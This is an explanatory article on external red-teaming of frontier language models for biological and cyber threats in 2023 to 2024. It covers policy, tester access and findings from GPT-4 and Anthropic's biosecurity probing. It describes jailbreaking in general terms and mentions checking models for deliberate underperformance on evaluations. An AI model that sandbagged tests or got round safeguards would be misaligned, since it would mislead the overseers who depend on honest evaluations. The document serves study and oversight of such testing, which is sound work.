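# External red-teaming of frontier language models for biological and cyber threats, 2023 to 2024

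## What external red-teaming is and who took part

External red-teaming of a language model is structured testing in which people from outside the company that built the model act as adversaries to find out what harm they can get it to do. In 2023 and 2024, the companies that built frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, opened them to biologists, security specialists, research institutes and two governments. In much of this testing, the companies wanted to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, either before its release or soon after.

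Libraries and search engines also help people, so testers look for uplift, which means how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separated two effects. A model might speed up someone's misuse of biology "relative to solely having internet access", which saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway, or it might let people do things that were out of reach before, which increases the number of people capable of misuse.

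A high score on a biology exam doesn't establish either effect, since the answers may be easy to find with a search. Such an exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that testers use to score and compare models. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they take time to build, and they measure what a model can answer rather than uplift, which is what a person gains from using it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that human testers are most useful where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows what a good one would measure.

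In 2023 and 2024, people used "red-teaming" to mean both measuring what a model could do and testing its safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring with which a developer tries to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. The results of either kind of test are hard to interpret without the other, because weak safeguards matter less on a model that knows little biology, and the safety of a very knowledgeable model depends on its safeguards.

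Official definitions of red-teaming do not settle what kind of work the term covers. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* includes the search for "harmful capabilities". President Biden's definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is a search for "flaws and vulnerabilities", a phrase that fits poorly when a model answers a biology question correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the term more narrowly still. Its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* uses "red teaming" only for jailbreak attempts and has other names for question-answering, practical computer tasks and probing by scientists. If a company says only that outsiders red-teamed its model, readers therefore learn little about what the outsiders did.

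Biology and computer security are both dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to people who repair the software and to people who attack it. Dual use makes safeguards hard to design, because a developer who blocks too much also blocks researchers and defenders. It also makes results hard to publish, because a detailed account of where a model helped most could help someone cause harm. Such an account could be an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Much of what the public knows about the testing comes instead from system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its testing and risks, which some companies call model cards or model reports.

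### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side so that planners could see their plans as an opponent would. Computer security specialists adopted the idea. In the 1970s the US Air Force had "tiger teams" try to break into its own machines, and in 1997 a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to get into Defense Department networks during an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Security testers of this kind look for vulnerabilities, which the system's owner then fixes.

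OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began similarly. Ahmad and colleagues date its use of outside red-teamers to DALL-E 2, an image generator launched in 2022. For its earlier models GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI had made only preliminary risk assessments. Testers of the DALL-E systems found a gap in the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

To test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, OpenAI recruited outside specialists, because its priorities now included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, OpenAI listed the "frontier risks" they had covered: help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, increased cyber risk, risks from the model's use of tools, and self-replication. Anthropic's earlier published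 red-teaming had relied on crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, but in 2023 the company turned to biosecurity experts. While most people can recognise an insult, very few can judge whether a technical answer about biology is correct, and even fewer can judge whether it would help an attacker.

The analogy with computer security is weaker once a tester has found that a model knows something dangerous, because the developer often has no single flaw to fix. It can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict access, or decide that the knowledge adds too little to matter. That last decision depends on a judgement about uplift, and the developer has a commercial interest in the outcome.

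### Who counts as an outsider

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for bringing in outsiders: to discover new risks, test safeguards, add specialist knowledge and obtain an independent assessment. They write that independence strengthens trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". How much it strengthens trust depends a good deal on who the outsider works for.

Many testers were individual experts whom the developer chose and paid. They tried the model and reported what they found, and the developer decided what to do about it. Developers also hired contractors to design and run studies. These contractors had a say in the method as well as the findings, but they still worked for the developer. Other testers belonged to organizations that answered to someone other than the developer, such as a minister or a board of trustees. These organizations could in principle publish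 results that the developer disliked, but they needed the developer to give them access to test a model before its release.

In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends that outside testers have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. Few testers in 2023 and 2024 had all four. Experts paid by the developer had knowledge and access but limited independence. The government institutes were independent of the companies, but NIST said they jointly tested a Claude model in a limited time and with finite resources. As early as July 2023, Anthropic called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national-security evaluations, with the protections needed to handle sensitive findings.

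Among the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic published the most about their outside testing for biological and cyber threats. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, also used outside testers. Gryphon Scientific, a small biosecurity consultancy in Maryland, worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND, a nonprofit research institute in California with a long history of defence work, ran its own study of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) tested models for the British government, and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of NIST, did so for the US government.

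### Why biology and cyber came first

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. The White House gave two examples of the most significant risks, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

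In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; models' use of tools and their interaction with other systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. For weapons, the concern was that a model might "lower barriers to entry". For cyber, it was that a model might help someone find and exploit vulnerabilities, though the document adds that defenders might want the same capability.

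The phrase about barriers is the closest the text comes to giving a reason, and it is a fair one. In both fields, lack of skill is part of what keeps malicious people from doing serious harm, and a patient, knowledgeable assistant might supply that skill. Five days later, Anthropic added the practical point that governments already know these threats and that their national-security communities employ people who can help build the tests.

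The companies had also started before the White House asked. Four of the five areas match the risks for which OpenAI said its testers had examined GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that list after the commitments, so they may have influenced its wording, but the testing took place months earlier. Anthropic wrote that it had advocated for the commitments as well as joining them. The White House seems to have written down what some leading companies were already doing and asked the rest to do it too.

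The document gave outsiders little to enforce. Where the commitments concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations with each significant new release, but each could decide for itself which information about dangerous capabilities was not "responsible to publicly disclose" and withhold it. The commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as the AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out the day they were announced.

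### The executive order of October 2023

Biden made part of this a legal duty on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. Using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register text defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples included substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons, and enabling powerful cyber attacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

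Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of these models had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (the parameters, which are enough to run a copy), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

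Biden's order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until then, companies had to give the government the results of any testing they had done on a short list of dangers, which included help for non-state actors in acquiring biological weapons and the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. They did not have to run such tests or publish the results. NIST released a first public draft of its guidance on misuse of these models on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order.

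The arrangement lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June 2026 he signed a narrower one, Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Cyber capability alone determines which models qualify, although the original concern also included biology. The White House finalised the framework for these reviews in August 2026 but had not made it public when CBS News reported on it the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

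### Two institutes, several names

The British government launched UK AISI at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the Biden administration announced US AISI the same week. Neither had a legal right to see an unreleased model, so both relied on agreements for access. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

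Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Kyle had the stronger case on biology and cyber, since chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks headed the list of risks that the new name was meant to reflect.

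The US announced its change in sharper terms. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department still kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the centre's examples of "demonstrable risks", and kept the voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI later described more than a year of work with the centre on its models' cyber and chemical-biological capabilities; this work began before the renaming and continued after it.

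The American body's position changed more in 2026. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), and by October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent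 leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). People outside government therefore now depend largely on the developers to learn what the centre's testers find.

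## How developers chose testers and gave them access

OpenAI's white paper of November 2024 is one of the fullest public accounts of how a developer arranges outside testing. In it, Ahmad and colleagues use "campaign" to mean a single exercise with a defined scope, and they divide a campaign into four steps: choosing the risk areas and the testers; choosing the version of the model; supplying an interface and instructions; and collecting the findings and turning some of them into repeatable tests.

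### The steps of a campaign

Before any outsider sees the model, the developer's staff work out who might misuse it, for what and against whom, which security specialists call threat modelling. They draw on early test results, problems with previous models and the uses they expect. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a short companion to the white paper, explains that the company's internal teams set the first priorities based on what they know of the model, and that outside experts later refine or widen them.

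Those priorities largely determine whom a developer invites. Scientists and security specialists suited GPT-4, but for the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI cared more about misinformation and bias. In science and security, Ahmad and colleagues want testers to ask where a model's abilities "meaningfully alter the risk landscape", for example in speed, cost or the expertise a person needs. To judge this uplift, a tester who only converses with the model has to estimate what somebody could have done without it.

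After choosing a version of the model, OpenAI staff decide how testers will access it. An API lets testers send many requests automatically, the consumer product shows them what an ordinary user would see, and a purpose-built platform can display several answers to one request side by side. The instructions may be open-ended if OpenAI wants to discover unfamiliar risks, or they may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the form of the report. Testers usually record the request and the answer, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why.

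OpenAI's staff then compare the findings with the company's rules for how its models should behave, and decide whether to write a new rule if none applies. Some findings become automated tests. For DALL-E 3, staff had GPT-4 write many more requests like the testers' and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to check the system's responses. Testers of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can speak, noticed that it occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI used their data to build a safeguard against this and a test of whether the safeguard works.

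Automated tests appeal to developers because human red-teaming is slow and expensive, and its results go out of date as the model changes. Automation is better suited to testing refusals, which a classifier can recognise, than technical answers, which still need an expert's judgement. Ahmad and colleagues expect the level of expertise needed to rise as models improve.

### What each version of a model can reveal

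Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, which follow a model from its early training to its public release.

| Version tested | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early version without safeguards | What the model can do before the developer restrains it, including unfamiliar risks | How safe the released model will be; often its full ability too, since a model at this stage is harder to use |
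| Pre-release version with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests; abilities that later training has added | How safe the released model will be |
| Pre-release version with safeguards in the model and in the system around it | Whether some of the surrounding safeguards hold | How well the developer detects misuse and acts on it, since those defences may not be running yet |
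| Released product | How the whole system behaves, with monitoring, enforcement and connected tools | Any problem in time to fix it before the public has access |

For biological and cyber threats, the early version matters most and is the hardest to get right. A raw language model continues text. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and usually teach it to refuse harmful requests at the same stage. The raw model does not refuse, but testers may find it so clumsy that they underrate what it knows. If they test the finished model instead, they may mistake a refusal for ignorance. A research-only model avoids both errors because it has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and the developer restricts it to vetted testers. Ahmad and colleagues do not list this kind of model separately.

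OpenAI had used nearly the same arrangement with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, experts found it hard to get revealing behaviour out of the raw model. Testers instead used an early version that followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, along with precursors to the released model.

By 2024 OpenAI was giving testers successive versions of a model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases between early March and late June: 10 people tested early versions, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, 65 tested versions with more advanced safeguards, and 65 tested the final candidates through the iPhone app. More than 100 people from 29 countries took part. Most of the testing focused on the risks of a model that speaks, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI organised testing than of what the company knew about biological or cyber risks.

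### The people who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model, and worked with more than 50 before releasing it in March 2023. The best public evidence about their working conditions is *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of them. The testers each spent 10 to 40 hours with the model over several months, and OpenAI paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour.

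Fifty people working those hours would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at a cost of $50,000 to $200,000 if all earned the same rate. OpenAI lists thirteen main fields of expertise, from biorisk, chemistry and cybersecurity to education and law. An even split would have given each field roughly 40 to 150 hours. In that time a specialist can find alarming answers, but can hardly establish how often the model gives them or whether a novice could use them.

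OpenAI said it chose testers for their research or experience, which favoured people with advanced degrees or careers in industry, and that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. The company thought its recruitment had probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

The testers disagreed about how well the exercise had gone. Many told Murgia that OpenAI had been rigorous, and the security testers saw the model's answers become considerably safer over the months. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could aid crime, wanted a public ledger of incidents after release because systems behave differently once people use them in practice. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*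 that this kind of testing had to go further. OpenAI itself, in its system card, calls the work "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

### A standing pool and a public contest

In September 2023 OpenAI began keeping a pool of testers instead of recruiting them before each major release. OpenAI (2023) invited experts in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and more than twenty other fields to join its Red Teaming Network, which it would call on at various stages of a model's development. Members could contribute as little as five hours a year. They did not need experience with AI, but OpenAI wanted people with "no conflicts of interest". It would select members for each project, pay them for that work, and usually require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It described the network as a complement to outside audits.

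A month earlier, a contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, had taken nearly the opposite approach. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the summary of the organisers' report reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers were two nonprofits and a hacker group called AI Village. They objected that laboratories usually test models in private, where the people who build a model also define how to check it.

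Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. If everyone had one session, the total would be about 1,900 hours, close to the highest estimate for GPT-4, but each person would have had less than a tenth of the time that the least busy GPT-4 tester spent. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) observed in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that testers with little time concentrate on harms that are easy to produce and may leave difficult ones untouched. The DEF CON tasks covered factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. A contest like this would have been a poor way to study help with biological weapons, because that testing needs scarce expertise and produces results that nobody should post online.

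The comparison between models was also weak, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training, others supplied complete systems with extra filters, and the published conversations carried no company names. The contest's main contribution was the large set of conversations that the organisers released for others to study. A successor event at DEF CON in August 2024 concentrated on one openly available model, OLMo. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how contestants earned cash by showing that the model's documentation needed to disclose more about its abilities or hazards. A panel from the model's safety programme judged their reports.

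### Who controlled the findings

OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name in its GPT-4 system card and adds that taking part was not an endorsement of the company's plans or policies. The card presents the testers' findings in OpenAI's words, with examples that the company says it "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns.

The network's announcement warned applicants that their work might remain confidential indefinitely. Two years later, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), though the agreements of 2022 and 2023 may have differed. In one excerpt, the assessor keeps the right to use the work for research and publication, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which implies that OpenAI owns the work under some contracts. The assessor may publish only for non-commercial purposes and with OpenAI's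 written approval. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work, anything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the agreement.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. It ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about publicly released versions without approval. The company keeps its veto over early publication while a model is unreleased, which is when a warning could still affect the release.

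A developer can also end a tester's access. Nathan Labenz, who co-founded a video software company and tested GPT-4, describes being removed from the programme in *From Poetry to Programming*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast Labenz hosts. By Labenz's account, the removal was for discussing worries about the model with AI experts and leaders, and for urging an OpenAI board member to look into the gap between the model's capabilities and its controls. This is one side of the story, and a company has reasons to stop testers from talking about an unreleased product. Labenz also credited OpenAI with taking safety more seriously afterwards. Still, testers who want to be invited back have a reason to be careful about with whom they share concerns.

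Early access probably compromises testers' independence more than payment does. At the reported rate, a GPT-4 tester earned between $1,000 and $4,000, which is unlikely to sway a salaried professor. Months of early access to the most capable model in existence could be worth far more to someone who studies or sells AI. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this advantage under the heading "picking early winners", but they treat it as unfair to competitors and do not discuss its effect on a tester's candour. Both payment and access matter to an organization whose main business is testing models, because it could lose income as well as access if it lost a developer's goodwill.

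### Too many practices under one name

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether red-teaming was defined clearly enough to reassure anyone. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises with public records, including OpenAI's work on GPT-4, Anthropic's on two Claude models and the DEF CON contest. The exercises differed in their purpose, who did the testing, what the testers could use and what happened afterwards. Only half led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour, none produced a full account of costs, and none ended in a decision to withhold the model. The researchers argued that presenting such a varied activity as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them safer.

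Feffer and colleagues saw some value in the work, since in every case testers had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They wanted a record that others could judge, so they drew up questions for developers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These include what level of risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, and who is responsible for fixing what they find.

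Developers largely accepted the criticism. OpenAI had already written in its GPT-4 system card that it was looking for clearer terms than "red team", partly "to avoid false assurances". Ahmad and colleagues cite the Carnegie Mellon paper, agree that red-teaming is no panacea and thank Feffer for advice. In a talk that OpenAI summarised in *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), Ahmad called red-teaming a measurement tool and not a definitive solution. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) concedes that there is "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether the practice works.

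None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this proves little, since the models may have been safe enough. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether a test could have affected the release unless the developer said in advance what result would stop it. Ahmad and colleagues also concede this, writing that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", which a developer cannot supply by itself.

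### How deep the access went

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers needed more access to models. Most outside testers had black-box access, which let them send the model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. Noam Kolt, a co-author, is also on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 testers.

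One argument for letting testers do more than question a model is that questions can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because no one can try every possible input. An auditor who sees only the final answer also cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter stepped in. And a developer that knows the questions can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying problem. Being able to fine-tune the model matters most when testing for dangerous knowledge, since safety training often hides an ability without erasing it, and a small number of new examples can bring it back. OpenAI's four levels of access all concern which version of the model testers receive, and none includes the weights.

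Ahmad and colleagues reply that deeper access "might be useful" for studying a model's internals and drawing out its full capabilities, but that their four levels of access were effective for assessing the risks of deployment. Developers also worry that the weights could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses remotely without receiving the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. They also point to the confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors.

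*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access provides evidence about the actual system with less risk than deeper access. For biological and cyber threats, whether an audit needs more depends on how an attacker would reach the model. If attackers can only send it messages, experts can learn much of what matters by questioning a research-only model. If attackers could steal the weights, or the developer plans to publish them or sell fine-tuning as a service, the auditors also need to try fine-tuning.

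### Testers without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model without being chosen by its developer, but in early 2024 doing so could break the developer's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research, including work on jailbreaks. Companies could sue researchers or close their accounts without explanation. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often.

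The evidence for a wider chilling effect is weaker. Longpre and colleagues drew it from informal conversations among themselves and their peers, and they admit that this sample leaves out people whom the rules had deterred altogether. They also found that companies often enforced the rules laxly. A researcher who depends on an account for other work may still not want to risk losing it, and may choose a safer topic than weapons or hacking.

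Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its vulnerability disclosure rules, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that a company would not have to guess whether a suspicious request came from a scientist or an attacker. For biology, this vetting seems the most useful part of the proposal, because a company cannot take back a dangerous answer it has given to the wrong person.

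Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour, which had covered conventional security research, to also cover "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours covered only security research, and both companies reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. No company's safe harbour could protect a researcher from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

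### What OpenAI changed by November 2025

In its 2025 account, OpenAI distinguished between kinds of outside help that it had previously grouped under one name. It separated independent evaluations, in which an organization applies its own methods, from reviews of OpenAI's methods and from probing by subject experts. It reserved "red teaming" for attempts to break particular safeguards. Under these definitions, much of the work that biologists and chemists did in testing GPT-4 would now count as expert probing.

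Testers had also gained deeper access. For GPT-5, released in 2025, organizations that tested biological and cyber risks received versions with and without safeguards. Some assessors could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to check whether it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also shared selected results from its own tests, a modest form of what Casper and colleagues had called outside-the-box access. Biology experts used a research-only model on scenarios they had devised, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like them. The instructions now included assessing uplift, although the scores were still expert estimates.

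Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI itself fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case. It asked outsiders to review this work, arguing that few organizations other than the large AI companies could repeat it. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the reviewers' advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such reviewers can criticise the method, but they have to trust that the developer ran the experiment properly.

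OpenAI also says that it offers to pay every outside assessor, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It still requires non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. Several assessors have published their own reports under these terms, including METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing advanced models. Readers can compare those reports with OpenAI's summaries, but they cannot see anything the company asked an assessor to remove.

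## What experts found when they probed models on biology

In expert probing, a specialist questions a model about their own field and judges whether the answers are accurate and would help someone who meant harm. A specialist can catch errors that others would miss, press the model when an answer is vague, and notice when it supplies something that textbooks leave out. But the method has no control group, so it gives only a rough idea of uplift.

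### GPT-4 and the hours it saved

In its assessment of GPT-4, OpenAI grouped biological weapons with nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons. Testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases several hours sooner with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" quickly and in terms a non-expert could follow. It thought people without formal scientific training would benefit most.

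This was a rough attempt to estimate uplift. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, the number of testers or the average time saved. It also gave one result for all four kinds of weapon, so readers cannot tell whether any of the largest savings came from biology. The testers were specialists, who know what to search for and can recognise a good source. A novice might have saved more time because they had more to learn, or lost that time by following a wrong answer.

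OpenAI reported that the model was often too vague to be useful, proposed impractical solutions, or made factual errors that could have delayed or defeated anyone who relied on it. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the mistaken answers often sounded convincing. OpenAI added that an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get. Its testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model in an attack.

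Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, tested GPT-4 for about ten hours, mostly using a version without the safety features, and wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said, according to Gaulkin's *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...* (2023). Her opinion is weak evidence about biology because she studies unintended conflict between countries and tested the model on disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data. Gaulkin also wrote that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods, which suggests that the comparison with search engines was informal.

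Experts who had not tested the model disagreed about what OpenAI's findings meant. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such a weapon, but found it "more worrying" that the model could cut research time. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks saw little sign in the system card that GPT-4 could guide the scientific work that follows background reading.

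Much of this disagreement is about what stops would-be attackers now. Saving a few hours of desk research hardly matters if the obstacle is months of skilled laboratory work, but it could matter a great deal if many of them give up early because they cannot make sense of the literature. Neither OpenAI nor its critics had data on which is closer to the truth, and questioning a model cannot provide any.

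### Anthropic's project with Gryphon Scientific

While OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, Anthropic began a longer study of biology alone. In a July 2023 post, it described six months of work and more than 150 hours with "top biosecurity experts", whom it did not name. That December, Rocco Casagrande of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific gave more detail in a statement for a US Senate forum on AI, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). He wrote that Anthropic had asked Gryphon to red-team its models and that Gryphon had been doing such work for developers since February. The dates fit, so the post and the statement almost certainly describe the same project.

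Anthropic probably spent at least as much expert time on biology as OpenAI had for GPT-4. It thought 100 hours or more were necessary, partly because biologists first have to learn how to get good answers from a model.

Before questioning the model, Anthropic and its experts defined which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurately and how often the model would have to provide it. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, then wrote several dozen questions about knowledge gaps that could hold an attacker back.

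The experts used a secure interface that Anthropic had built for the testing, without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on its public products. The model apparently still refused some requests, since the experts had to learn to jailbreak it. When a jailbreak failed, they may have underestimated what the model knew.

Anthropic reported that its model could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge that was accurate, useful and detailed. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied but frequent in some. Casagrande said the models made frequent mistakes and sometimes invented answers, but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few of the critical ones nearly always. Casagrande, who had spent decades in biosecurity, was "surprised and dismayed". A member of Gryphon's staff judged the models' help with common laboratory problems in that person's own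 specialty to be as good as a postdoctoral researcher's.

### Sometimes right and reliably right

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, and a tester who asks only once learns very little. Gryphon asked each question at least ten times, which is enough to distinguish questions a model nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong, but not much more. With ten attempts, the margin of error on a success rate can be as wide as 30 percentage points either way. Even if all ten answers are wrong, the model might be right about a quarter of the time.

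Gryphon and the developers needed more precision to compare models over time. They took versions that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier and asked them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, which reduces the margin of error to about one percentage point. If Gryphon asked each question 10,000 times, it collected more than 120,000 answers, too many for experts to mark by hand. Casagrande did not explain how Gryphon marked them, but a program may have done most of the marking, since Anthropic wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests.

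Repeating a question also shows why the same model could be more useful to an expert than to a novice. If a model gives one right answer in ten, a virologist can pick it out, but someone without training can't tell which of the ten plausible answers is correct. Asking again may not help, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The difficulty grows quickly if the person needs several correct answers in a row. The table gives the chance of getting all of them right, assuming that the person has to accept the first answer each time and that errors are independent.

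| Chance that a single answer is right | Chance that 5 answers are all right | Chance that 20 answers are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real projects are more forgiving than this, since people can check some answers elsewhere and recover from some mistakes. Still, the arithmetic explains how a model can dismay an expert and be of little use to a novice. For the same reason, late improvements in accuracy may matter more than early ones. An increase from 90% to 99% looks modest on a benchmark, but it raises the chance of getting all twenty answers right from about one in eight to more than four in five.

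Neither column of the table describes a trained scientist with bad intentions, who can discard most of the wrong answers. Such scientists are therefore likely to be the first to benefit from an unreliable model, even though they need it least. This applies mainly within their own field, because outside it they are novices too.

### Larger models and the first safeguards

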